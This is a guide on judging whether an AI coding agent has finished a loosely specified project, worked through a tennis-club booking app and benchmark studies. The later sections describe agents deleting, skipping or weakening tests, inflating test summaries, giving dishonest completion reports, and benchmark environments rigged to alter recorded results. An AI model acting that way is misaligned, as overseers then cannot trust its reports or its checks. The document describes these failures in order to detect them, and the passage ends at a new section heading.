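# How to Decide Whether an AI Agent Has Finished a Loosely Specified Software Project

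## What it means to finish software that was only loosely described

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a terminal, an editor and a browser, and decides when to stop. People now ask such agents for whole products in a sentence or two, and get back a program with a report that it is done. Someone then has to check whether the program is acceptable, which software engineers call acceptance testing and have practised for decades. A short request makes this harder because it leaves most of what the program must do unwritten.

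Suppose a tennis club asks two competent, honest builders to "build an app where members of our tennis club book courts and the manager can see who has paid." The first builder has only known clubs with a yearly subscription. She gives every member a login, draws a grid of courts and hours, and adds a page where the manager ticks off members who have paid their subscription. The second assumes that players pay by the hour, so in his app a member picks a court and pays by card, and the manager sees a list of bookings with the money received for each. Both apps fit the request, but the second is nearly useless if the club charges by the year, and neither builder could have known from the request how the club charges.

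Payment is the most expensive gap, but the description also leaves open how long a booking lasts, how far ahead a member may make one, whether members can bring guests, who gets a refund when it rains, and whether one member may see that another has not paid. *Requirements Validation*, a teaching checklist, counts a requirement as unambiguous when "exactly one system is defined".

A loose specification leaves open much of what the finished product must do, so many different systems would satisfy it. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as the normal case. Developers ask agents to define an interface or choose between architectures, and they seldom specify a task so tightly that only one implementation would do.

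Some requirements go unstated because they are too obvious to mention. Nobody at the club wrote that two members must not hold the same court at the same time, or that bookings should survive a server restart, but a builder who got either wrong could hardly blame the request. Other details are missing because the club has not decided them or forgot to mention them. An evaluator who mistakes an open choice for a requirement will reject an app that works, which is a false fail. Mistaking a requirement for an open choice leads to a false pass, in which the evaluator accepts an app that does not work.

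### Matching the request and serving the club

Testers distinguish verification, checking whether a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, checking whether it meets the needs of its users and other stakeholders in the setting where they will use it. These definitions come from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's entry-level syllabus, *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), which also warns of an "absence-of-defects fallacy". A team can test every stated requirement thoroughly, fix every defect it finds, and still ship a system that doesn't help the customer's business.

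It takes only a few minutes to verify that the club's app does what the request says, which is to let members book courts and let the manager see who has paid. Both builders' apps pass. A third app that let two families book the same court for Saturday at ten would also pass, because the request doesn't rule out double booking. Nearly everything that separates a good app from a bad one is missing from the request, so deciding whether the app is finished depends mostly on validation.

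Acceptance testing covers both checks. According to *SWEBOK v4*, a reference guide to software engineering, it aims to establish that the system satisfies both the requirements and its end users' expectations, and those users generally run the tests or take part in them, doing the tasks they wanted the software for. At the club, the manager might use the software to find out who owes money. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines acceptance criteria as what a system must satisfy before a user, customer or other authorised body accepts it. Each criterion is one checkable statement.

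Evaluators largely deal with a missing specification by writing one themselves, and a list of criteria for the club's app is the natural place to start. Checking the app against that list is verification, but it doesn't replace validation, because the list is a guess about what the club needs, and an app can meet every criterion even if the guess is wrong. Somebody still has to show the list to the manager or justify each criterion with something better than the evaluator's own taste.

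### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever an evaluator uses to determine the correct behaviour: a written rule, a reference program (an existing program whose behaviour the new one must reproduce) or a judge. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The survey found that researchers had made great progress in generating test inputs automatically but much less in deciding whether the outputs were correct. Barr and colleagues write that in most industrial testing, the tester has no formal specification and must check the behaviour by hand.

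*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". This is correct because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, but an oracle needs a source for that rule. The paper classifies oracles by their source of authority, which is what one would cite to defend a verdict, and distinguishes seven such sources. Most of them provide almost nothing for judging the tennis club project.

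| Source of authority | What the club's app has to offer |
|---|---|
| A specification | One sentence |
| A separate program that should behave the same way | None, unless the club wants a copy of a product it knows |
| An earlier version of the program | None |
| The program's own code and existing tests | Plenty, but they would confirm any bug already present |
| Failures that need no explanation, such as crashes | Available as soon as the app starts |
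| Criteria that a person supplies | The manager and the members, if somebody asks them |
| The judging model's own knowledge | Whatever it has learned about booking apps in general |

Using a language model to grade the app does not add an eighth row to the table. As Mughal and Bilal point out, "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is reached, and the judge may be relying on a specification, on a person's criteria, or only on its training. The difference matters when someone disputes the verdict. Suppose the judge rejects the app because members cannot cancel a booking. The rejection is well supported if the manager asked for cancellations. The fact that booking apps usually have them also supports it, but less strongly.

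An oracle can give a false pass or a false fail, and Barr and colleagues define a property that rules out each error. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts an observed behaviour *a*, and G(a) that the behaviour is right. The oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), which rules out false passes, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), which rules out false fails. An oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but in general no oracle is both. An oracle may also give no verdict on some behaviours, a result that *SWEBOK v4* classes as inconclusive. Evaluators of loosely specified software should expect to need this third outcome often.

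Barr and colleagues also allow for oracles that return a probability. If such an oracle is clearly more likely to be right than wrong on a given case, repeating the question can raise confidence as high as one likes. This condition is hard to meet. Asking a language model five times about the club's refund rule does not help if it misreads the rule the same way each time.

Barr and colleagues concede that, on one philosophical view, correctness is simply whatever a human judges to be correct. On that view the club itself could be the perfect oracle, but its people may disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls a single true oracle "an unreasonable assumption", since one engineer's or user's idea of right behaviour may differ from another's. The club's manager, for example, may want a public list of late payers that the people on it oppose.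 In practice, the paper lets one person decide, in its case whoever wrote the proposed code change. An evaluator of the club's app likewise needs to know who settles disputes.

Judgement is still possible because people can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, takes this point from a 1980 paper by Elaine Weyuker. Few people know offhand what 1.465732 × 2.74312 is, but anyone can reject 7,000,000. An evaluator who doesn't know how long a booking should last can still reject an app that books two families onto one court at the same time. Such checks are called partial oracles, and they miss some faults. For example, a check of the output alone would pass a plainly broken program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and return 4.

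Kaner also describes a list of eight expectations that testers use to explain why a behaviour seems wrong, including consistency with comparable products, with users' expectations and with the product's evident purpose. He likes the list for writing bug reports but found it nearly useless for designing automated tests, because his students recited it and never arrived at a check specific enough for a machine to run. "The app should suit its members" is also too vague, so an evaluator has to turn it into a specific check, such as "a second member who tries to book a taken court gets a refusal".

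### Judging a large program from samples

An evaluator with few oracles can still read the code of a small script, but agents now produce programs too large for that. *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) describes a run at the company Factory in which agents rebuilt gdal, a command-line tool for map data, in 115,000 lines of code. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than fourteen working weeks to read it all, and might still not know what the program is missing.

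A program also has too many possible states to check them all by running it. If the invented club has six courts, fourteen bookable hours a day and a booking window of fourteen days, its timetable has 1,176 slots, each free or taken. That gives 2^1176 possible states, a number with 355 digits, even without counting payments. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, from an earlier edition of the guide, notes that exhaustive testing of even a simple program could take months or years. Every practical judgement therefore rests on a sample of behaviour, which can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none.

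Much then depends on who chooses the sample. Luan observes that an agent's own checks are limited to the scope of the work that produced them. If the second builder never thought about cancellations, neither his code nor his tests will cover them, and every test will pass. ISTQB gives a similar reason for using independent testers, who bring different assumptions and so notice different failures. But developers' familiarity with their own code helps them find many defects efficiently, so independent tests should supplement the builder's own.

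Independent tests are not quite enough if the builder can see them. The agent can run visible tests while it builds, but it never sees hidden tests, which the evaluator runs only after delivery. In Luan's words, "once a sparse sample becomes visible, it becomes the target", and passing it then shows that those cases work but little about the rest. The gap between visible and hidden test scores can be measured. When the specification is loose, hidden tests are also risky because their author may require choices that the specification left to the builder. For example, a test that looks for a button labelled "Reserve" fails a good app whose button reads "Book". Gorinova and colleagues object to grading against a single reference solution for the same reason, and want tests of behaviour that many different solutions could pass.

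### Four questions inside "is it finished?"

People who ask whether the app is finished may want to know whether it runs, whether it does what the club asked for, whether the work behind it is real, or whether somebody else can build on it. The answer can easily be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

The easiest thing to check is whether the app runs, which takes almost no knowledge of tennis clubs. The evaluator installs it on a machine other than the builder's, starts it and opens a page. An app can fail this check for a trivial reason, such as a missing settings file, even when the rest of the work is sound. It can also pass and still double-book courts.

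The oracle problem makes it hard to tell whether the software does what the club asked for, because the request must also include the obvious things that nobody wrote down.

A feature can pass its tests and produce correct-looking output without doing the work it is supposed to do. A stub is code that stands in for a feature without doing its work, such as a payment function that always returns "paid". Stubs can be used honestly. ISTQB lists them as a normal part of a test environment, and in Factory's gdal run, one list of remaining work covered about sixty commands under the heading "Stub frontier". They become a problem when the builder reports them as finished. A faked feature goes further because it appears to work, but its output doesn't come from the work it is supposed to do. For example, if the manager's page shows a fixed list of names marked "paid", it will look right in a demonstration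 but won't change when a new member pays.

You can hardly tell from the app's behaviour whether others can build on it. Gorinova and colleagues point out that an agent can pass every test and still leave code that a reviewer would reject immediately. Suppose the builder has copied the price rule into every page that mentions money. The app works fine until the club decides next spring to charge for guests, and then someone has to change each of those pages. How much this should count depends on the club's plans. It may not matter for an app that has to last one weekend tournament, but for one that will handle subscriptions for years, it probably matters more than a few missing conveniences.

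### The order of the work

The evaluator writes the acceptance criteria before looking at the product, because an evaluator who writes them afterwards tends to lower them to fit what the agent built. The evaluator then checks each claim in the agent's own report, runs hidden tests, and uses the product through its interface, or playtests it if it is a game. For qualities that tests can't capture, a person or a language model grades the product against a rubric, a list of criteria scored one by one. Finally, the evaluator searches the code for stubs and faked features, judges whether others could maintain and extend it, and reaches a verdict on evidence that will still be incomplete.

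## Writing the acceptance criteria before inspecting the work

An evaluator who has only the club's one-sentence request can turn it into a list of criteria in three passes. First, she copies out everything the request states. Then she adds what any competent engineer would take it to imply. Finally, she notes what the builder must decide because the request doesn't specify it, and marks these points as open, meaning that any sensible choice passes.

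### Stated, implied and open

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, offers a simple test for the first pass. A requirement is explicit if the auditor can quote a clause that states it, and implicit otherwise. A writer can safely leave obvious requirements unstated when the reader shares the same background. A coding agent can infer that two matches can't be played on one court at the same time, but a tennis club has to tell it that court one is kept for juniors on Wednesdays.

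Most disputes are about whether a point is implied or open. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, settle such cases by imagining several competent developers who have read the specification but have seen neither the tests nor the original solution. If each wrote a correct solution, would they all pass? The researchers give this question to language models that look for unfair tests in coding benchmarks. The models classify each demand as specified, established by convention or existing code, or left open. For each open demand, they describe a reasonable solution that would fail it.

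The same exercise works by hand. The criterion "the manager clicks a Payments tab" is too narrow, because it would fail an equally good app that lists payments on the manager's front page. Both apps would meet the criterion "the manager can find out who has paid". The criterion "the app never gives one court to two members at once" can stay, because nobody can describe a good booking app that fails it.

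### Twenty criteria for the tennis club

This is one possible list for the invented club, with eight stated criteria, eight implied and four open.

| No. | Kind | Criterion | What supports it, or what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated | A member can open the app and use it without the builder's help | "an app" |
| 2 | Stated | A member can book a court for a chosen day and hour | "book courts" |
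| 3 | Stated | The member can choose any of the club's courts | "courts", in the plural |
| 4 | Stated | Different members can each make their own bookings | "members" |
| 5 | Stated | The club can enter its own courts and members in place of sample ones | "our tennis club" |
| 6 | Stated | The manager can open a view of payments | "the manager can see" |
| 7 | Stated | The view names each member who has paid | "who" |
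| 8 | Stated | The view shows real payment status: a new payment changes that member's entry and no other | "has paid" |
| 9 | Implied | Two members cannot book the same court at the same hour | Both would turn up to play |
| 10 | Implied | Members can see which hours are free before they book | Booking would otherwise be guesswork |
| 11 | Implied | A member learns whether a booking succeeded | The member has to know whether to come |
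| 12 | Implied | Bookings and payments survive a restart | The club relies on them for days or months |
| 13 | Implied | The app refuses an hour that has already passed | Nobody can play then |
| 14 | Implied | One member cannot alter another's booking | Members could take each other's courts |
| 15 | Implied | Members cannot mark themselves as paid without paying | The manager could not trust the list |
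| 16 | Implied | Somebody can cancel a booking, which frees the court | A mistaken booking would block the court |
| 17 | Open | How long a booking lasts | Any length, if bookings never overlap |
| 18 | Open | How far ahead members can book | Any limit or none, if the app applies it consistently |
| 19 | Open | What members pay for | Subscriptions or single bookings, if the payment view is correct on that basis |
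| 20 | Open | Whether members can bring guests | Either, if guest bookings also satisfy criterion 9 |

A stricter reader might move criterion 5 to the implied group, since "our tennis club" doesn't explicitly call for data entry. Criterion 16 is also borderline. It requires only that somebody can free a court, so the builder decides whether members may cancel their own bookings and how late.

The evaluator can still check the open criteria, because an app has to keep to whatever choice its builder made. If bookings last ninety minutes and one starts at ten, the app must refuse another on the same court at eleven.

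Criterion 19 is a problem because both builders pass it no matter how the club charges. The evaluator can ask the manager how the club charges before she finalizes the list, and the answer turns criterion 19 into a stated requirement. But then the builder also has to get that answer before starting work, or the evaluator will be grading against a requirement the builder never had.

### Fixing the list before delivery

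Seeing the product first can tempt an evaluator to lower her criteria and change what she thinks to ask. Someone who has just watched a card payment go through will think of declined cards and refunds, but may never wonder whether this club charges by the hour.

Aggarwal and Hu provide a little evidence on how strong this effect is. They withheld the original solution from their judges partly because it might anchor them. Showing it changed the verdict on 5 of 138 tasks, while simply repeating the run changed the verdict on 6. So the effect looks small for language models judging small bug fixes. The experiment didn't test whole applications, which give an evaluator much more to be swayed by, or human evaluators, who may be easier to sway.

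A dated list also lets the builder and the club see that nobody changed the criteria after delivery. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, requires three reviewing models from different families to all accept a specification. Their votes count only if they refer to the same cryptographic hash of its text, a fingerprint that any edit would change. At the club, the evaluator could simply email the list to the manager before the app arrives.

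The benchmark's makers also disclose that the people who wrote and reviewed the specifications had seen the hidden tests, so the specifications and the tests aren't independent. An evaluator who already has a test suite in mind runs the same risk of reading requirements into the request because her tests check them.

She will still find problems she didn't foresee, such as the app emailing all the members whenever one of them books. She can add a criterion for such a problem, but only if any competent engineer would have accepted it as implied on the first day. Late additions belong under their own heading, with a reason for each, so that a reader can see the result with and without them.

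### What a test may fairly demand

People who build benchmarks often face the same problem, and they have largely arrived at the same rule, which *Relic* (2026) describes as a distinction between hidden test instances and hidden requirements. If the specification calls for handling all valid JSON files, a hidden test may use any valid JSON file. If it calls for the data formats JSON and CSV, a hidden test for a third format, YAML, adds a requirement that the builder never saw. Similarly, a request for an error log does not justify a test that accepts only one exact message.

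*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to 100 web applications that agents build from a written description. Every tested feature must be in the specification or be something a qualified engineer would see as clearly following from it. Any email address or username that a tester types must be given in the specification or be the tester's to choose. A language model drafted the specifications and the workflows, which are sequences of user actions with the result expected at each step. Two product managers edited both and, before the freeze, went through each workflow line by line to confirm that the specification covered everything it tested. A language model checked for remaining mismatches, and people fixed the ones it found.

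The specifications are much longer than the tennis club's sentence. According to Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, they fall between the short prompts people usually type and a full product requirements document, and were meant to let independent developers each build an app that passes every test. This removes much of the looseness that the club's evaluator still has to deal with.

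The published example, a small social network called Zeeter, illustrates the rule. Its specification limits posts to 280 characters, and one workflow tests 281 and then 280, which is clearly fair. Another workflow checks for a success message after a member saves a profile. The specification doesn't include this message, but the general instructions that every agent receives with the task call for user feedback on all operations. An evaluator who had read only the specification would have removed the step, even though it has some support in those instructions. For a real client, "the request" likewise includes earlier emails, attached files and any standing instructions to the agent.

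Other benchmarks enforce the rule with a separate reviewer. In *BackendForge* (2026), one agent proposes harder tests and another rejects any test that requires behaviour the visible specification does not uniquely support.

In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent must build or extend another agent from requirements published in four parts. The goal describes what the product is for and what counts as serving its user. The interface contract specifies how to start the product and which files it must deliver. The constraints limit what the builder may change, install or call, and the resources list the available data and services. For a scientific PDF translator, for example, the interface contract gives the exact command that will launch the program and the name of every output file. Hidden test cases can then cover requirements stated in these four parts, even ones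 that the builder's two example cases leave out.

The interface contract does the most to make the tests fair. Without an agreed way to access the program, a sound product can fail because a file has the wrong name. For the club, the contract might be two lines saying that the app opens in an ordinary browser and comes with one manager login and two member logins. The goal is the sentence itself, a constraint might forbid storing card numbers, and the resources might include the club's spreadsheet of members. The evaluator loses nothing by sending these to the builder, since they don't reveal any of her tests.

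### Criteria that demand what nobody asked for

Even careful people write unfair tests, and the best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a bug report and the code, and hidden tests grade its change. Those tests come from the original human fix, so developers wrote them to confirm one particular solution. Three experts reviewed every candidate task for such problems before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

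OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) shows how much the benchmark's original screening missed. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The review found material faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

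In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of one implementation. One bug report, for example, is about adding support for Python's type hints to a diagramming tool. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions, so they crash at the import if a working solution uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for functionality that the description left out. One original change fixed three separate bugs in a mathematical function called `nthroot_mod`. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

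These percentages apply to a hard subset, as *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out, and unfair tests are one reason a task ends up in it. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the tasks outside the subset. Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 and flagged 23%, counting a task only when two language models from different companies both classified its tests as too demanding. On tasks with known answers, their method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

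Unfair tests also distort comparisons between agents, because an agent that has seen the answer before can meet a requirement the task never states. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows it recalling the parameter from the release notes for Django, the web framework used in the task.

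OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026, retracts that recommendation after an audit. An automated pipeline found 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 34.1%, including some whose tests were too weak. The auditors tried to separate true underspecification from reasonable ambiguity, which a developer can often resolve by studying nearby code. A builder starting from an empty folder has no nearby code and has to rely on common practice in booking apps, which settles fewer questions.

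Removing unfair demands can also go too far. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests they had flagged, and 61% of 2,186 previously failing solutions then passed. Some of these solutions may have been wrong and passed only because the test was weaker. When the same loosening was forced on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failing solutions passed. If the evaluator at the club has written that the app must refuse a taken court with the words "Court already booked", she should keep the refusal, drop the exact wording, and check that the looser criterion still fails an app that double-books.

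### Letting the agent ask

So far the builder has had to work from the request alone. A human contractor would ask the manager how the club charges, and an agent could too, but few evaluations allow it to ask questions. *SLR-Eval* (2026) looked at the 26 coding benchmarks that accompanied flagship model releases between October 2025 and October 2026 and found that 24 treat the specification as correct and complete.

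Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *ICAE-Bench* to test agents on vague requests. They started with 480 real open-source projects in 12 programming languages. From each, they derived a detailed requirements document and a set of tests that check only inputs and outputs. They then cut the document down to a vague request, reducing the average length from 6,764 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) to 276. The agent sees only this request, but can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The simulated user is a language model that can return only prewritten answers, at most three points at a time, or a stock reply when nothing matches, so it can't invent requirements or leak the tests. Because the missing details come from an existing program, every question about them has a definite answer.

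The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. No model got more than 13 of the 480 projects entirely right. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 (73.7% against 69.6%) but scored a point lower, so finding out what the user wanted did not guarantee building it. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, the researchers also gave agents all the recoverable answers at the start. Four of the six models did worse with these answers than with the original document, which contained the same requirements in an organised form.

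Asking more questions helped only up to a point. With GLM-5.1 as the builder, the pass rate on the smaller set rose from 22.9% with eight questions to 37.4% with sixteen, then fell to 34.4% with twenty-four. The drop is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that something other than missing answers eventually limits the pass rate. Giving the same model a few example cases as runnable files raised the pass rate from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it could have obtained the same examples by asking. A client might get a better app by supplying two or three worked examples, such as what the payment page should show after a particular member pays.

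Newer models do better on a similar test. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed every acceptance test on 67% of the tasks, the highest of nine models. In a second run from the same conversation, the researchers quizzed the agent on the requirements, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. They kept this run separate because a quiz question can reveal a requirement. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the quiz, so it evidently understood some requirements that it failed to implement correctly.

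### Whether failing to ask should count against the agent

An agent clearly shouldn't be penalized for failing to ask questions when it had nobody to ask. Tran and colleagues tell their agents that they cannot interact with the user, and an agent in that position can only make a sensible guess. Asking shouldn't earn credit in itself either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. *CONTRA* (2026) scores agents partly on the share of their questions that were needed, including any they ask about fully specified tasks.

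There is a good case for counting it when the agent could ask, the client could have answered, and the answer would have changed the product substantially. How the club charges meets all three conditions. The refund rule for rain may not, because the club may never have decided on one. Simulated users make asking look more useful than it is, because they always have an answer and a real manager often doesn't.

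Even then, the fairest penalty is usually just to fail the product on the criterion it misses. If the agent could have learned that members pay by the year and built hourly card payments anyway, the app fails criterion 19, as settled by the manager's answer. Deducting more for not asking would punish one mistake twice. However, an agent that also didn't ask but guessed right would go unpenalized. This hardly matters to a club that wants one working app, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing an agent for the next fifty jobs. That person should score the agent's questions separately, as Li and colleagues score understanding.

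If the agent had no way to ask, criterion 19 is still open when the evaluator judges the work, and the club may still turn the app down. The agent can limit the damage by stating in its report that it assumed payment by the hour, and by keeping the rule in one place where somebody can change it. If the agent never mentions the assumption, the manager is left to discover it when the first member complains.

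## Checking the agent's own report that it is done

Suppose an agent builds the club's app and reports, "The booking app is complete. Members can book any of the six courts, the app blocks double bookings, payment integration works and the manager's dashboard shows who has paid. All 24 tests pass." These claims may all be true. The evaluator can use them as a list of things to check, since each describes something she can observe.

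### Turning claims into checks

"Payment integration works" is too vague to test until she has decided who does what and what should then be different. The checks for this invented report might be:

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| Members can book any of the six courts | Book each court as a member, then find all six bookings from the manager's login |
| The app blocks double bookings | Request one court and hour from two member logins, first in turn and then at the same moment |
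| Payment integration works | Make one payment in the payment company's test mode and find it in that company's own records |
| The dashboard shows who has paid | Pay as one member and confirm that only this member's entry changes |
| All 24 tests pass | Run the tests on the delivered files, count them and read what they require |

She also looks in the agent's report for a claim that matches each of her twenty criteria. She finds none for cancelling a booking (criterion 16) or surviving a restart (criterion 12). An agent that has built a feature usually mentions it, so she tests those two early.

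Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a guide for developers, recommends making the agent supply evidence such as test output or a screenshot. Checking this evidence takes less time than repeating the work, but a screenshot shows only that a page once looked right on the agent's machine. Longer reports aren't necessarily more reliable, since a detailed hand-off note can describe a library that does not exist.

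### Reading the log

The agent's log records the commands it ran, their output and the files it changed. The log of a large project is too long to read through, but the evaluator can search it for test runs. She starts with the last one and reads its output rather than the agent's account of it. If the agent edited the booking code after that run, "all 24 tests pass" describes an older version of the app.

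Next she checks whether the number of tests has changed since earlier runs. If it fell from 27 to 24, the log should show whether the agent deleted three tests, skipped them or ran only part of the suite. Most test programs count skipped tests separately, but an agent can easily turn "24 passed, 3 skipped" into "all tests pass" in its summary.

A weakened test is harder to find because it still runs and passes. To find one, she has to compare the test files before and after the agent's changes. A test that once required the app to refuse the second member may now require only that the server responds. The grader in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* restores the test files from protected copies before every run and counts only an outright pass, so a skipped, deleted or renamed test counts as a failure.

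Agents normally see tests fail while they work, so a failure midway through the log matters little if the same test passes later. If the test never passes, the agent may dismiss the failure as old and unrelated to its work. The evaluator can check this by running the same test on the code from before the agent's change. The excuse is weak if the project started from an empty folder, as the club's did, because the agent wrote whatever is failing.

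### What a passing test run is worth

The November 2026 study behind BOBA measured how much agents can learn from their own tests. Researchers at Amazon turned stretches of the history of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Ten agents attempted each chain eight times. Each request began a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. After each submission, a separate grader ran hidden tests for that request and all the earlier ones. The agent got no feedback from the grader, and the next request followed whether or not the tests passed.

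The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains. Much of the drop would occur even if requests failed independently, since twenty requests with a 95% chance each would all succeed only 36% of the time. But earlier mistakes also make later requests more likely to fail. The researchers gave three of the models the same requests, starting either from the developers' own code or from code with an unnoticed mistake. The requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the code with the mistake, though for one model the difference was small enough to be chance.

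Agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions, so lack of testing doesn't explain the failures. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% of all submissions, and 59% of the failures came after a passing run. The study's explanation is that agents test what they wrote rather than what was requested. Self-testing can still be useful, and on whole web applications the agents that do more of it also tend to succeed more often.

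The researchers sampled 600 submissions, half of which the grader had failed, from earlier runs of five models. They used fixed rules to search the commands, the test output and the agents' closing messages.

| What the agent did | Submissions that failed (300) | Submissions that passed (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Saw a test fail at some point | 76.7% | 62.3% |
| Got a pass on its last test run | 78.0% | 73.0% |
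| Claimed success at the end | 79.3% | 69.7% |
| Got a pass on its last run and claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

Claims of success were somewhat more common among the failures, but that difference came mostly from one model, Claude Fable 5. In at least 43 of the 300 failures (14.3%), the agent's output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still showed it failing. The true share may be higher, because agents often print only a summary line. Searching the log for unresolved failures would therefore have caught at least these 43 bad submissions. The study doesn't report how many good submissions the same search would have flagged.

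In the main runs, a second model re-ran the suspicious cases and attributed 795 of 4,787 failures, about 17%, to faults in the hidden tests. But these agents had detailed specifications. An agent working from the club's one sentence has less to test against, so its passing tests are probably weaker evidence that the project is finished.

The agent's reasoning in a log can also contain a warning of a fault that the visible tests miss. In one of the study's examples, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, which are labels that change what a Python function does, to a library for command-line programs. Each worked on its own. The next request, in a new conversation, asked for decorators that could be combined. The agent saw that the existing decorators had been added only in the previous commit and decided that nobody depended on their old behaviour, concluding, "There was no earlier decorator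 contract to preserve". It rewrote them, tested the combined form and reported that the work was complete. All 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed, as did the new hidden test, but two tests from the earlier request failed because the decorators no longer worked alone.

In 38.5% of first failures in a chain, the new feature passed all its own tests but earlier behaviour broke. So if the club asks for guest bookings next month, the evaluator should also repeat her checks on ordinary bookings.

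### Dishonest summaries and honest mistakes

A false report can be a mistake, or the agent may have had good reason to know it was false. Developers publish some measurements of this in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

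That is a large improvement, but an honest summary can still be wrong. In BOBA, Fable 5 submitted work as complete that introduced a new failure in 8.4% of the requests graded on its first attempts. The two figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that choosing a more honest model won't remove the need to check its work.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the same card's account of 886 sessions from Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude Mythos 5. The account describes the model skipping verification steps that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. In its card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often complies when a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, tells it to assert things it knows are false. The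 evaluator should therefore ask to see the instructions given to the builder's agent. A line such as "always assure the client that the work is finished" would make the agent's report nearly worthless as evidence.

### Starting the software on a clean machine

The first check that doesn't depend on the agent is to build and start the software on a fresh virtual machine. The evaluator asks for one named version, copies over only the delivered files, and follows the written instructions exactly, noting every step she has to guess.

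The club's app could fail here because the agent installed a package by hand and never added it to the list of dependencies. The agent may also have created the database tables while experimenting, so the app works with the old database file but crashes with an empty one. Or a payment key may exist only in the settings of the agent's machine. If the key is written into the code instead, the app starts normally but sends the club's money to the builder's account. To catch this, she also has to search the files for keys, passwords and addresses that belong to the builder's machine.

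BOBA runs the agent and the grader in separate containers, which are isolated software environments, and passes only the project's version history between them. This keeps the check away from the agent being tested. BOBA adopted the separation after using a model to repair environments that failed to build. It had accepted a repair if the reference solutions then gave the expected results inside the environment, but an audit found environments rigged to pass, including some with code that changed the recorded test results. BOBA dropped all 32 environments that the audit flagged.

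A well-known dispute from January 2026 concerned this check. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, announced that its agents had worked for nearly a week on a web browser and written over a million lines of code. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes its chief executive as writing that the browser "kind of works". Two days after the announcement, a pseudonymous developer tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. The developer's post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), also reports finding no version among the last 100 that compiled cleanly.

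Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, confirmed that the project's automated checks were failing and that it came without build instructions. By 19 January Cursor had added instructions, and Willison used them to build a working browser on his own computer. It displayed Google's home page and his own site with visible glitches.

embedding-shapes guessed that the agents had never tried to compile the code. There is a better explanation in Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with the engineer behind the project. Lin had deliberately let agents commit small errors that others would soon fix, because insisting on a perfect build every time slowed the whole system down. That is a reasonable way to run two thousand agents, but it means that a version picked at random may not build. In Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, he accepts that such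 a system needs a separate branch where an agent cleans up a snapshot before release. An evaluator should ask for that snapshot.

Even the version that built successfully could not run JavaScript, which most modern websites need. One agent had disabled it while other agents were still writing the JavaScript engine.

### Letting a separate agent decide when to stop

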